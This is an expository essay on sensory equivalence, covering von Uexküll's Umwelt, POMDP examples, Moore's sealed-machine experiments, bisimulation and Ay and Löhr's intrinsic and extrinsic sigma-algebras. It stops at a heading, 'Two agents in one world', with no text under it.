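# Sensory equivalence: how different worlds can look the same to an agent

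## An agent, a world and the sensors between them

Two states of a world are sensorily equivalent for an agent when it cannot tell them apart through its sensors, whatever it does. The agent may be an animal, a person, a robot or a computer program. It senses its surroundings only through some channel, such as a nose or a camera, which passes on only part of the information about them. Which differences are lost, and can the agent recover any of them by acting or waiting?

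Many office lights are switched off automatically by a passive infrared sensor, which detects heat through a segmented lens and reacts when a warm shape moves from one segment to the next. A person sitting perfectly still causes no such change, so the sensor gives the same reading as it would in an empty room, and the lights go out after a set time. *Presence Detection in Connected Lighting Systems* (Taylor, Blitzer and Beeson, 2022) describes trials of such systems in New York classrooms and offices. In one trial, an evaluator sat in a closed room and made small movements while another kept the time. All 11 systems tested this way kept the lights on for moderate hand and arm movements, but only seven did so when the evaluator moved little more than the fingers. The other four turned the lights off, as they would in an empty room.

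Whether two situations look alike therefore depends on the sensor as well as on the situations. It also depends on time, because a person who is sitting still will eventually move, and the readings will then differ. It depends on what the agent can do as well, since a lighting system with a buzzer could startle the person into moving. A useful definition of sensory equivalence has to cover whole sequences of readings and the agent's actions between them.

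### The loop and the Umwelt

The idea has a history in biology. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), the Estonian-German biologist Jakob von Uexküll described an animal's environment as only part of the surroundings that a human observer sees around it. He used the German word *Umwelt* for this part, the one that exists for the animal. It includes both what the animal perceives and what it brings about.

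Von Uexküll's best-known example is the tick, which he describes at more length in *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men* (1934), another translation of the same book. The female tick is blind and deaf. She waits on a twig until she smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals give off, and then lets go. If she lands on something warm, she looks for a hairless spot and drinks, but if it is cold, she has missed and climbs back up. Experiments with artificial membranes showed that she will drink any fluid of the right temperature, from which von Uexküll concluded that she has no sense of taste. At that point in her life, she can't tell blood from another warm fluid. People also fail to tell some stimuli apart. Two compass points set a little more than a centimetre apart feel like two points on the neck but like one lower down the back.

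Von Uexküll also described a loop between perception and action, which he called the function-circle. An animal responds to stimuli, its responses change the outer world, and those changes alter the stimuli that reach it next. Researchers on robots and embodied cognition now call this the sensorimotor loop. *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (Ay and Löhr 2018, a preprint of a 2015 article) gives it a general mathematical form with four parts: a world, sensors, a memory and actuators (the parts through which the agent acts, such as muscles or motors). At each step the world produces a sensor reading, the reading changes the memory, the agent picks an action based on its memory, and the action and the present state of the world together produce the world's next state.

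In this picture, the world can affect the memory only through the sensors. An earlier paper, *Higher coordination with less control* (2009), shows this with the arrows in its causal diagram. The world also includes the agent's body, as *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (2014) states explicitly. A robot's controller has to learn about its own arm through sensors, just as it does about a wall.

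Sensing and acting do not contribute equally to an agent's Umwelt. Ay and Löhr consider a passive observer, which can have a rich Umwelt even though it only senses and cannot act. They also consider a blind actor, which acts but senses nothing. It has no Umwelt, because only an outsider could notice the effects of its actions. Acting helps an agent distinguish more only when the results reach its sensors.

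### Kernels, policy and sensor process

A world state is a complete description of the agent's surroundings at one moment, as an ideal outside observer would give it. The rest of the loop consists of rules, which mathematicians call kernels, that turn one thing into probabilities for another.

The sensor kernel, β(s | w), is the probability of reading s in world state w. The world update kernel, α(w′ | w, a), is the probability that the next world state is w′ if the current one is w and the agent takes action a. The policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed so far. If the agent has no memory, its policy depends only on the latest reading and is written π(a | s), as in *Evaluating Morphological Computation in Muscle and DC-motor Driven Models of Human Hopping* (2015). These definitions also cover deterministic systems. For example, a noiseless sensor's kernel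 contains only zeros and ones.

*Partial Observability*, by Sutton and Barto, presents students of machine learning with a puzzle in which a tiger sits behind one of two doors, left or right. An agent that listens hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85 and on the wrong side with probability 0.15. Opening a door starts a new round, with the tiger placed at random. In a simpler version, a sound reaches the agent at every step, and the agent never sees what is behind a door it opens. This world has two states, one for each position of the tiger, and two actions. After "listen" the tiger stays where it is, and after "open" it is behind each door with probability 0.5.

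Suppose the agent gets one reading, acts once, and gets a second reading. The probability of the pair is

P(s₁, s₂ | w₁, a₁) = β(s₁ | w₁) × Σ α(w₂ | w₁, a₁) β(s₂ | w₂),

where the sum runs over the places the tiger may be in at the second step. If the tiger starts on the left and the agent listens, the chance of hearing "left" twice is 0.85 × 0.85. If the agent opens a door instead, the second sound is as good as a coin toss, and the chance is 0.85 × 0.5.

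| Probability of hearing "left" twice | Tiger starts left | Tiger starts right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent listens | 0.7225 | 0.0225 |
| Agent opens a door | 0.425 | 0.075 |

Continuing the same calculation indefinitely gives the sensor process, which is the probability distribution over whole sequences of readings, given a starting state and a sequence of actions. Here the two starting states have different sensor processes, so the agent can gather evidence about which one it began in, but it can't be certain. An agent that starts out thinking both sides equally likely, then listens twice and hears "left" both times, should put the probability of "left" at about 97 per cent. If its hearing were right only half the time, every entry in the table would be 0.25, and longer sequences would not help either. The two states would then give the same sensor process for every sequence of actions, which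 is what Ay and Löhr mean by sensory equivalence.

We can fix the actions in advance without losing generality, even though real agents react to what they sense. The formulas in Armstrong (2018), *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, show that the probability of any history of readings and actions is a product of two factors. One is the probability that the policy chooses those actions given the readings so far, and the other is the probability that the world produces those readings given the actions. The policy's factor doesn't depend on the world's starting state. So if two starting states give the same probabilities of readings for every fixed sequence of actions, they also give the same probabilities of histories under every policy.

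### Distinctions as sets

We can also describe what an agent can tell apart by listing the yes-or-no questions about the world that it could answer. Kaelbling et al. (1998) use a suitable example, a corridor of four cells in a row. The third cell holds a goal, which the agent recognises when it gets there. The other three look identical. The agent can try to move east or west. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. If a wall blocks the movement, the agent stays put.

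A single reading divides the cells into two classes, {1, 2, 4} and {3}. Ay and Löhr call a set of states a distinction if knowing a state's class is enough to decide whether the state is in the set. Both classes are distinctions, and so, trivially, are the set of all four cells and the empty set. The set {1, 2} is not a distinction, because an agent that knows only that it is in {1, 2, 4} cannot tell whether it is in one of the first two cells.

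If the agent tries to step east once, its chance of seeing the goal is 0 from cell 1, which is more than one step away, and 0.9 from cell 2. From cell 4, at the eastern wall, the chance is 0.1, because only a failed move takes the agent west. So the three cells that looked the same have different sensor processes. If we group cells by what acting can reveal, each cell is in its own class, and all 16 possible sets of cells are distinctions.

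A collection of distinctions of this kind is a σ-algebra (read "sigma-algebra"), which means it is closed under "not" and under countable "and" and "or". Anyone who can settle some questions can also settle any question built from them with these operations. With finitely many states, the list of classes and the σ-algebra carry the same information. With infinitely many, different σ-algebras can have the same list of classes. For example, one σ-algebra on the line contains only the countable sets of points and their complements, while another also contains all intervals. Both divide the line into single points, but only the second includes the distinction between points to the left of zero and the rest. Ay and Löhr therefore work with sets of distinctions from the start.

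They caution that the σ-algebra sets a limit on what an agent could work out, but doesn't describe what it does work out or consciously experiences. For example, if an agent has one sensor for A and another for B, the two readings together determine whether "A and B" is true, but nothing inside the agent has to respond to that combination.

### Hidden Markov models and POMDPs

Computer scientists usually model the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the world has hidden states that change with the agent's actions and that the agent can learn about only through observations. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. If the agent only watches, the model is a hidden Markov model. Textbook POMDPs also include a reward for the agent to maximise, but Armstrong leaves it out and treats any reward as part of the observation,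 which is convenient here. An agent in a POMDP can keep a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state, updated after every step. In the corridor of Kaelbling et al., an agent that starts out equally unsure between cells 1, 2 and 4, moves east and does not see the goal should give them probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probabilities become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent needs the correct kernels to compute these probabilities. Much of the difficulty with sensory equivalence comes from no longer assuming that it has them, since an agent with only its readings and actions has no independent access to α.

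### Two states, or two worlds

Whether an agent can tell apart two states of a single world is a different question from whether it can tell apart two whole worlds, each with its own states and kernels. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) provides two useful terms for the second question. An interface is the set of probabilities of observation sequences given action sequences, and a world model is any hidden mechanism that would produce that interface. An agent cannot tell apart two worlds with the same interface, however different their hidden mechanisms are.

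The tiger example shows that telling two worlds apart is a separate problem from telling apart two states of one world. In the first world the sounds are right 85 per cent of the time and the tiger starts on the left. In the second the sounds are wrong 85 per cent of the time and the tiger starts on the right. Every sequence of sounds has the same probability in both worlds, whatever the agent does. An agent that knows which world it is in can still find the tiger by listening. An agent that does not know can learn only that the tiger is on the left if its ears are good and on the right if they are bad, however long it listens. (Looking behind the door would settle the question, but it would add a new kind of reading and so change the interface.) With the coin-like ears, the agent cannot tell the two states of its world apart, but it can tell that world from the first one, where repeated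 listening produces long runs of the same sound.

### What counts as a test

"Indistinguishable" also doesn't specify which tests the agent may run. Accounts of indistinguishable worlds, from sealed machines in automata theory to the brain in a vat, differ mainly in the tests they permit. Four versions are relevant here, and the office light can illustrate all of them.

1. *Passive watching.* The agent has no influence on what happens and compares only sequences of readings. The motion sensor by itself is in this position.
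2. *One policy.* The agent acts, but always by the same rule, and two worlds need to agree only on what can happen under that rule. A controller that does nothing except switch off the lights after ten quiet minutes never meets a room's response to a buzzer.
3. *Every action sequence.* The two worlds must agree whatever the agent does. If the controller has a buzzer, the comparison includes every pattern of buzzing.
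4. *What would have happened under other actions.* The lights went out at noon and the sitter waved. Would the same person, at the same moment, also have moved if the buzzer had sounded instead?

In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) examine the gap between the second test and the third. They compare models that cover all future actions with models that cover only the actions a given agent can or does take. They liken the remaining actions to paths on a map that the agent never follows, and call those paths counterfactual. Armstrong uses the word more strictly, for the fourth test. He imagines several agents in the same environment, with every chance event resolved the same way for all of them, and asks for the probability of what they would jointly see if they acted differently.

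If two worlds agree on every action sequence, they also agree under any single policy, and under passive watching if doing nothing is an available action. Armstrong proves that agreement on the fourth test guarantees agreement on the third. The reverse implications fail in general. Research on causation has a close parallel in Judea Pearl's hierarchy of seeing, doing and imagining, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) restates. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves that the probabilities of what one observes never determine all the probabilities of what would follow from intervening, unless one adds assumptions about the causes at work. Experiments are limited too. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) points out that researchers who have given patients a drug cannot rerun the trial on the same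 patients as if they had never taken it. A single agent has the same problem with the fourth test, because it sees the outcome of the action it took but never the outcome another action would have had under the same chance events.

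## Moore's sealed machines

The limits on what an agent can find out are easiest to see in a machine with finitely many states and no randomness. The American mathematician Edward Moore studied such machines in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). He imagined an experimenter who can feed symbols into a sealed machine and read the symbols that come out, but cannot look inside.

In a Moore machine, as it is now called, the current state alone determines the output, and the current state and input together determine the next state. Inputs correspond to the agent's actions and outputs to its sensor readings. Because the machine is deterministic, a single difference in output for the same inputs proves that two starting states differ, whereas the agent listening for the tiger could only gather evidence.

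Two states, in the same machine or in different ones, are indistinguishable if every sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. Sensory equivalence is the same idea for worlds that may involve chance. Two machines are indistinguishable if every state of each has an indistinguishable partner in the other. Some of Moore's theorems concern an experimenter who has the machine's full table of transitions and only wants to know which state it is in, while others concern one who knows neither the table nor the state.

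### Sorting the states

The definition covers infinitely many input sequences, but someone with the table can deal with all of them in a few steps. An example is a box with a lamp and two buttons, 0 and 1.

| State | Lamp | After button 0 | After button 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | B | A |
| B | off | C | B |
| C | off | D | C |
| D | on | A | E |
| E | on | A | D |

Button 0 takes the box through three dark states, then lights the lamp, then starts again. Button 1 flips a hidden switch between D and E, but only while the lamp is on.

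Moore's procedure, partition refinement, first groups states that have the same output and then splits the groups until no more splits are needed.

1. Sort by the lamp. The groups are {A, B, C} and {D, E}.
2. Check which group each button leads to. From A and B, button 0 leads to another dark state, but from C it leads to a lit one, so C gets its own group. The groups are now {A, B}, {C} and {D, E}.
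3. Check again with the new groups. Button 0 takes A to B, which is in {A, B}, and takes B to C, which is not. So A and B separate, leaving {A}, {B}, {C} and {D, E}.
4. Check once more. From both D and E, button 0 leads to A. Button 1 takes each to the other, so both stay in {D, E}. Nothing splits, and the procedure stops.

After the first sorting, two states share a group if they give the same reading before any button press. Each later round extends this agreement by one press. *Minimization of automata* (Berstel, Boasson and colleagues, 2010) explains that two states agree on all experiments of up to h + 1 inputs exactly when they agree on all experiments of up to h inputs and each input takes them to states that also agree up to h. If a round leaves the groups unchanged, the next round would repeat the same comparison, so no later round can change them. D and E still share a group at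 that point, so they agree on experiments of every length, and the experimenter has no distinction that includes D and leaves out E.

The procedure also shows how long an experiment has to be. If any states differ in output, the first sorting gives at least two groups. Each further round that changes anything adds at least one group, and a machine with N states can't have more than N groups. So if two states can be told apart at all, N − 1 readings are enough, counting the one before the first press. This bound cannot be lowered in general, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Automata, experiments with*. But Berstel and colleagues report that only a few machines with N states need more than about log N rounds.

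To build the reduced machine, we merge each group into one state. In the lamp box, D and E become a single lit state from which button 0 leads to A and button 1 leads nowhere new. Larger machines can shrink more. Saranakomana (1975), in *Experiments with Finite State Machines*, reduces a nine-state machine to five states. (Bisimulation extends this kind of grouping to world models with probabilities.)

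The reduced machine is unique except for the names of its states, as Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996) prove in *Deterministic Automata*. If two reduced machines are indistinguishable, every state of the first has a partner in the second that gives the same outputs under every experiment. It has only one, because two partners would be indistinguishable from each other and the second machine would not be reduced. The same holds in the other direction, so the states pair off one to one. Each input also takes partners to partners. If some input took two partners to states that a further experiment could tell apart, that input followed by the experiment would have told the original partners apart. The two machines therefore have the same diagram except for the names of their states.

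The reduced machine includes everything that someone could learn by pressing the buttons and watching the lamp, but the box may contain more. The hidden switch, which no one could detect this way, may be a physical part that moves every time someone presses button 1 while the lamp is lit.

### A machine that hides its starting state

Moore used a four-state machine to prove that an experimenter cannot always find out which state a machine started in, even if the machine is reduced, meaning that every pair of its states can be told apart. Calude, Mills and Mills (2004) give the machine's table in *A Uniform Approach to Test Computational Complementarity*.

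| State | Output | After input 0 | After input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

State 4 is easy to recognise because it alone has output 1. Input 0 separates state 2 from states 1 and 3, because the next output is 0 from state 2 and 1 from the other two. Input 1 likewise separates state 3 from states 1 and 2. So for any two states, there is an experiment that tells them apart.

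If the machine starts in state 1, its first output is 0, which leaves states 1, 2 and 3 as candidates. If the experimenter then enters 1, the machine goes to state 3, as it would have done from state 2. If the experimenter enters 0, it goes to state 4, as it would have done from state 3. In both cases, two possible starting states have led to the same current state with the same outputs, so no later input can distinguish them. Choosing inputs in response to the outputs doesn't help, because the first input already makes two starting states indistinguishable. An experiment can identify state 2 or state 3 as the starting state if the experimenter happens to choose the right first input, but no single experiment can establish that the machine started in state 1.

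With a second copy of the machine in the same starting state, the experimenter could enter 0 into one copy and 1 into the other, and the two answers together would identify the starting state. With only one copy, running either test changes the machine's state and prevents the other test from working. Some physicists and computer scientists have compared this with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely a particle can have both a position and a momentum. The comparison is loose, because Moore's machine is always in a definite state.

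Merging two states loses no information about the starting state if the outputs have already distinguished them. Calude and colleagues describe another four-state machine in which the input sequence 10 gives a different result for each starting state. In a third machine, input 0 identifies the starting state if it is 1 or 3, and input 1 does so if it is 2 or 4. No sequence fixed in advance works for all four. But states 1 and 3 have output 1 while the other two have output 0, so an experimenter can always identify the starting state by reading the first output before choosing an input.

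It can be hard to tell whether an experimenter can always find a machine's starting state. If the experimenter can adapt to the outputs, a computer can decide this in roughly dn log n steps for a machine with n states and d inputs (Yannakakis, 2006). When this is possible, on the order of n² inputs are enough. For sequences fixed in advance, the question is PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists believe it has no fast general solution, and the sequence may have to be exponentially long.

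### Knowing the present without knowing the past

After one input, the experimenter with Moore's four-state machine knows which state the machine is in now. For example, if the outputs are 0 and then 1, the machine is in state 4, whichever state it came from. Moore proved that an experimenter who has the table of a reduced machine with N states can always work out its current state within N(N − 1)/2 steps.

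Saranakomana proves Moore's bound by elimination. The experimenter keeps a list of the states the machine could be in now. As long as two remain, some experiment can distinguish them, and its result removes at least one candidate. The list never grows, because each candidate has only one successor under each input. The first elimination takes at most one step, since a reduced machine with more than one state doesn't give the same output in every state. The second takes at most two steps, the third at most three, and so on, because when many candidates remain, a short experiment can separate at least two of them. Adding the numbers from 1 to N − 1 gives the bound.

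An agent may therefore have all the information it needs to act well from now on, even if it can never work out what state its world started in.

### What a finite experiment leaves open

Another of Moore's theorems covers the case where the experimenter no longer has the table. For any machine and any finite experiment on it, there are other machines, distinguishable from the first, that would have produced the same outcome. This is true even if the experimenter has several copies of the machine to work with.

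No finite experiment can distinguish a machine from every other machine, because a larger machine can copy its behaviour until the experiment ends and then behave differently. Suppose a box has a lamp that never lights, and someone presses its buttons 1,000 times. A different box, with 1,002 states, could count the presses and light its lamp at the 1,001st, so both boxes would give the same readings for the first 1,000 presses. One more press would tell them apart, but it would not rule out a third box whose lamp lights at the 1,002nd.

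Fields (2012), in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, concludes that finite observation can put a lower bound on the number of a machine's states but never an upper bound. If pressing button 0 twice on the lamp box gives "off, off, on", the box must have at least three states, because the same button leads from one dark state to darkness and from the other to light. No number of presses can show that it has no more than three. Fields adds that anyone can still build a model of the machine and test it further, but the theorem rules out treating the model as complete just because it has agreed with the tests so far.

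The experimenter can detect any particular counting box with enough presses, but there is always another with a higher count that would take longer to detect. The switch between D and E leaves only one question open, and no sequence of presses will ever answer it.

Opening the lamp box and looking at the switch would solve the second case, just as looking behind the door would solve the tiger case. In a similar example from Fields, an observer with only a Geiger counter can't tell a weak cobalt source from a stronger caesium source farther away if both produce the same count. If the observer can also measure the distance walked between two readings, they may be able to tell the sources apart. So when we say that testing can't remove some ignorance, we mean testing through the channels the agent has.

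### Identification with a known limit

The counting boxes need more and more states, so a limit on the number of states rules out all but finitely many of them. Moore showed that with such a limit, an experimenter can identify a machine from a single copy under two further conditions, which Yannakakis also lists. The machine must be reduced, because tests cannot distinguish an unreduced machine from its reduced form, though the experimenter can still identify that form. It must also be strongly connected, meaning that inputs can take it from any state to any other. Otherwise the first press might send it into one half of its states permanently, and the experimenter would never learn what the other half does.

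The method is again elimination. The experimenter lists every reduced, strongly connected machine within the limit, together with every state it could be in. As long as two candidates remain, an experiment can tell them apart. To see how long this takes, we can treat two n-state machines as one machine with 2n states, so that 2n − 1 readings are enough to separate any two distinguishable states. With m inputs and p outputs, there are at most n^(nm) · p^n / n! reduced machines with n states, not counting relabellings, and each has n possible present states. A rough upper bound on the number of readings is therefore

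(2n − 1) · n · n^(nm) · p^n / n!.

For a box with two buttons, one lamp and at most four states, there are fewer than 45,000 possible machines, including the smaller ones. Each machine has at most four possible starting states, and ruling out one combination of machine and starting state takes at most seven readings, so fewer than 1.3 million readings identify the box. At one reading per second, that would take about two weeks. The bound grows very quickly with the number of states, because the number of possible machines does.

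The result is only as certain as the limit of four states, which has to come from outside the experiment, such as from knowledge of how the box was made. A box that counts to two million would pass the same two weeks of tests. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, no algorithm can identify every machine when the number of states is unknown, although a large share of machines can be identified.

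Computer scientists now write programs that learn a model of a software system from its inputs and outputs. *Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration (Extended Version)* (2025) describes one that learns Moore machines, and treats two machines as equivalent if, starting from their initial states, they produce the same outputs for every input sequence. By that standard, a program that returned the four-state version of the lamp box instead of the five-state original would be correct.

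## A five-state world seen through one coin-like sensor

In a deterministic world, Moore's procedure puts two states in the same group exactly when no experiment can tell them apart. But if the world involves chance, it can separate states that no experiment could distinguish. Ay and Löhr give an example with five states, which an agent observes through a sensor that reads only 0 or 1.

### Sensory equivalence in symbols

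Suppose the world starts in state w₁ and the agent carries out a fixed list of actions, a = (a₁, a₂, …), whatever it senses. The probability that its first n readings are s₁, …, sₙ is

P(s₁, …, sₙ | w₁, a) = Σ β(s₁ | w₁) α(w₂ | w₁, a₁) β(s₂ | w₂) ⋯ α(wₙ | wₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) β(sₙ | wₙ),

where the sum runs over all the paths w₂, …, wₙ that the world could take. The formula for the tiger was the case n = 2. Two states w and w′ are sensorily equivalent if

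P(s₁, …, sₙ | w, a) = P(s₁, …, sₙ | w′, a)

for every list of actions a, every length n and every string of readings. A single list of actions that gives different probabilities is enough to separate w from w′, even if the agent would never choose it.

The intrinsic σ-algebra contains the distinctions between states that these probabilities support. It is the smallest σ-algebra that contains, for every list of actions, string of readings and number q, the set of states from which those actions produce that string with probability above q. With finitely many states, it consists of all unions of classes of sensorily equivalent states.

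### The five states

In Ay and Löhr's example the agent has only one action, so it can do nothing but watch.

| State | Sensor reading | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1, probability ½ each | 2 or 3, probability ½ each |
| 2 | always 0 | 4 |
| 3 | always 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 or 1, probability ½ each | 4 |
| 5 | 0 or 1, probability ½ each | 5 |

A world that starts in state 4 or 5 stays there, and every reading is a new toss of a fair coin. Any particular string of n readings therefore has probability (½)ⁿ.

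A world that starts in state 1 produces readings with the same probabilities as one that starts in state 4. The first reading is a fair toss. The world then moves to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability. The reading in each of those states is certain, but because the move is random, the second reading is still 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the first one was. After that the world stays in state 4. The string 0, 1, 0, for example, has probability ½ × (½ × 0 + ½ × 1) × ½ = ⅛, just as it does from state 4.

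From state 2 the agent gets a 0 and then fair tosses, and from state 3 it gets a 1 and then fair tosses. The classes of sensorily equivalent states are therefore {1, 4, 5}, {2} and {3}. The intrinsic σ-algebra contains 8 sets of states, out of the 32 that an outside observer could form.

States in different classes give the sensor readings different probabilities, but one run may not be enough to tell which class the world started in. Suppose the agent thinks all five starting states equally likely and first reads a 0. It can rule out state 3, and it should now give state 2 a probability of 40 per cent and states 1, 4 and 5 20 per cent each. Those figures will never change, because every later reading is a fair toss whichever state the world started in. If someone restarted the world many times in the same state and the first reading was always 0, that would point to state 2. So the intrinsic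 σ-algebra describes what the agent could learn if it knew the probabilities, which is usually more than it can learn from one run.

### Adding the world's dynamics

An outside observer who has the world update kernel α might want a different grouping, in which knowing the current group is enough to predict the next one. Ay and Löhr build this grouping in rounds, much as Moore did. They start with the groups that a single reading can separate, which here are again {1, 4, 5}, {2} and {3}. Then they split the groups wherever necessary to predict the current groups one step ahead. The chances for states 1, 4 and 5, which share a group, are as follows.

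| State | Moves into {1, 4, 5} | Moves into {2} | Moves into {3} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

State 1 has different chances from the other two, so it gets its own group, leaving {1}, {2}, {3} and {4, 5}. States 4 and 5 both move into {4, 5} with certainty, so nothing splits in the next round and the procedure stops. The 16 possible unions of these four groups, including the empty set, form the extrinsic σ-algebra.

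In general, the first σ-algebra, W₀, contains the distinctions that β makes. Each later one, Wₙ, keeps the sets in Wₙ₋₁ and adds the set of states from which action a leads into B with a probability above q, for every action a, every set B in Wₙ₋₁ and every number q. (Ay and Löhr's printed formula for Wₙ does not keep the sets in Wₙ₋₁, but their proof and answer for the five states need them.) The extrinsic σ-algebra is the smallest one that contains all the Wₙ. Ay and Löhr prove that no smaller σ-algebra can determine both the probabilities of the readings and, for each action, the probabilities of its own distinctions one step later.

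Mathematicians call a σ-algebra stable if it determines its own future probabilities in this way. *The Zhou Ordinal of Labelled Markov Processes over Separable Spaces* (2020) restates a theorem that builds the smallest stable σ-algebra from nested questions about the chances of the next step. Here, one such question is whether the world has a better than 40 per cent chance of next being in a state where the sensor always reads 0. The answer is yes for state 1 and no for states 4 and 5. The agent can't check this, because a 0 could come from a state that always gives 0 or from a fair coin.

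### Why the gap stays open

Ay and Löhr show in Proposition 6 that the intrinsic σ-algebra always lies inside the extrinsic one. With finitely many states, two states in the same extrinsic group are therefore always sensorily equivalent. The proof is by induction on the length of the string of readings. Two states in a group give each reading with the same probability, so they agree on strings of length one. Suppose that members of a group always agree on strings of length n. After the first reading, two states in a group move into each group with equal probability, and which member they land on doesn't matter, because all the members agree on the next n readings. So the two states also agree on strings of length n + 1.

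By the same proposition, the two σ-algebras are equal exactly when the current intrinsic class and the action are enough to predict the next intrinsic class, meaning that under each action, all states in an intrinsic class have the same chance of moving into each intrinsic class. The class {1, 4, 5} fails this condition.

Moore's machines always meet this condition, because each input takes indistinguishable states to indistinguishable states. In a world with chance, a state can have several possible successors, and the probabilities of the readings depend only on the average over those successors. States 2 and 3 each give different reading probabilities from state 4, but an even mixture of states 2 and 3 gives the same probabilities as state 4.

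Ay and Löhr point out that the agent lacks information about α, and that in general it couldn't get this information even from infinitely many observations and perfectly accurate estimates of every probability. All the probabilities it could estimate belong to sensor processes, and states 1, 4 and 5 all have the same sensor process. Restarts don't help either. A second copy of Moore's four-state machine was enough to identify its starting state, but a million copies of this world that started in state 1 would produce the same statistics as a million that started in state 4.

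Even an agent that had the true kernels could not find out which of the three states it began in. If it started by giving each of them a probability of one third, it should still do so after any number of readings, since any sequence of readings is equally likely from all three. The extrinsic σ-algebra is therefore a poor guide to what a better-informed agent could discover. It contains the distinctions that an outsider needs to describe how the world moves from group to group.

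### How exact the balance has to be

Computer scientists study the same two relations in labelled Markov chains, where the world moves randomly between states and each state shows a visible label. Two states are trace equivalent (or language equivalent) if they give every sequence of labels the same probability. They are bisimilar if the states can be divided into groups, with these two in the same group, so that all members of a group have the same label and the same probability of moving into each group. Kiefer and Tang (2024), in *Minimising the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, trace the first idea to work by Schützenberger and Paz on automata, and the second to Larsen and Skou, with an earlier version in Kemeny and Snell's textbook on Markov chains. Bisimilar states are always trace equivalent, which is Proposition 6 for a passive observer. A computer can work out either relation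 in time polynomial in the number of states.

In these chains each state has a fixed label, whereas the sensor in the five-state world adds some randomness. We can remove this difference by counting the reading as part of the world. State 1 then becomes two states, "1 showing 0" and "1 showing 1", and states 4 and 5 also split in two, making eight in all. From each of the eight, the next state shows 0 or 1 with probability ½ each. The outsider now needs only two groups, which are the same two classes that the agent can distinguish. So in this example the gap exists only because the outsider treated the randomness in the world separately from the randomness in the sensor.

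Other gaps remain wherever we draw that line. For example, a lamp might be dark for two steps and then stay either lit or dark forever, with equal probability. From one starting state, the first move decides the outcome, while from another, the second move does. The two states produce the same sequences with the same probabilities, but they are not bisimilar, because after the first move the outcome is decided only if the lamp started in the first state.

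Such cases depend on exact probabilities. In *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains*, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) studied which states stay equivalent when a chain's probabilities change but no new transitions appear. They proved that two states stay trace equivalent under all such changes exactly when they stay bisimilar under all of them. They also proved that if any such change can separate two trace equivalent states, an arbitrarily small one can. So if two states are trace equivalent but not bisimilar, some arbitrarily small change to the probabilities will separate them.

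A small change in probability can also break an equivalence in the five-state world. If state 1 led to state 2 with probability 0.6, the second reading would be 0 with probability 0.6, and state 1 would no longer be equivalent to state 4. States 4 and 5 would still be equivalent. But the agent might never notice a small imbalance. With a probability of 0.501, it would need on the order of a million restarts to tell state 1 from state 4 with any confidence, and without restarts it gets only one relevant reading.

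People sometimes create a balance like this on purpose. Kiefer and Tang describe a small program with a secret bit and a public one. One part of the program copies the secret bit to the public one, another copies its opposite, and a scheduler decides which part runs first. An attacker who watches the public bit sees 0 then 1, or 1 then 0. If the scheduler picks the order with a fair coin, both sequences are equally likely whatever the secret is, and the attacker learns nothing about it. If the part that copies the secret bit unchanged ran first 60 per cent of the time, each run would give the attacker a little information about the secret.

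### Which distinctions make up the Umwelt

Ay and Löhr identify an agent's Umwelt with the intrinsic σ-algebra, partly because it can be constructed from the sensor processes alone. They grant that the extrinsic σ-algebra might seem the natural candidate, since it includes both what the sensors register at once and what they register only later, and it gives a self-contained description of how the world moves. But constructing it requires α, to which the agent has no access. The intrinsic σ-algebra isn't always self-contained, since no single rule determines where the world goes from the class {1, 4, 5}, but only someone outside can notice this. Ay and Löhr also prove that, under mild technical conditions, some other world update kernel would produce the same sensor processes and make the intrinsic distinctions self-contained.

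This is a good choice if the Umwelt should contain only what exists for the agent. The extrinsic distinctions are still useful to anyone who might alter the world. An engineer who adjusts the odds in state 1 can change what the agent senses, but could not predict this from a description that treated states 1 and 4 as the same.

Von Uexküll divided the Umwelt into a *Merkwelt*, the world as the animal perceives it, and a *Wirkwelt*, the world as the animal acts on it. Ay and Löhr considered defining the two separately and then combining them. The Merkwelt is easy to define, because world states can be distinguished by the probabilities they give to sensor readings. They found no natural definition of the Wirkwelt, because actions affect the world but don't by themselves sort its states into kinds. They therefore took a Wirkwelt as given and compared ways of combining it with the Merkwelt for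 the passive observer, which only senses, and the blind actor, which only acts.

| | Distinctions in both worlds | Distinctions from either world, combined | Intrinsic σ-algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive observer | no Umwelt | the Merkwelt | at least the Merkwelt |
| Blind actor | no Umwelt | the Wirkwelt | no Umwelt |

If we keep only the distinctions that are in both worlds, the passive observer has no Umwelt, however much it can see. If we combine the two worlds instead, the blind actor has an Umwelt. Ay and Löhr reject both results, and the intrinsic σ-algebra avoids them.

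Acting can let an agent distinguish states that it could not otherwise tell apart. Suppose the agent in the five-state world has a button that moves the world from state 5 to state 2 and otherwise changes nothing. If the agent presses it immediately, the second reading is always 0 when the world starts in state 5, but a fair toss when it starts in state 4. The button therefore splits the class {1, 4, 5} into {1, 4} and {5}. A passive observer would gain the same distinction by waiting if the world moved from state 5 to state 2 on its own, which is why a passive observer's Umwelt can be larger than its Merkwelt. If the sensor instead gave a fair toss in all five states, the button would still move the world, but the only distinctions left would be the empty set and the set of all five states. The extrinsic σ-algebra would shrink to the same two sets, because its construction also starts from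 the sensor.

### Two agents in one world

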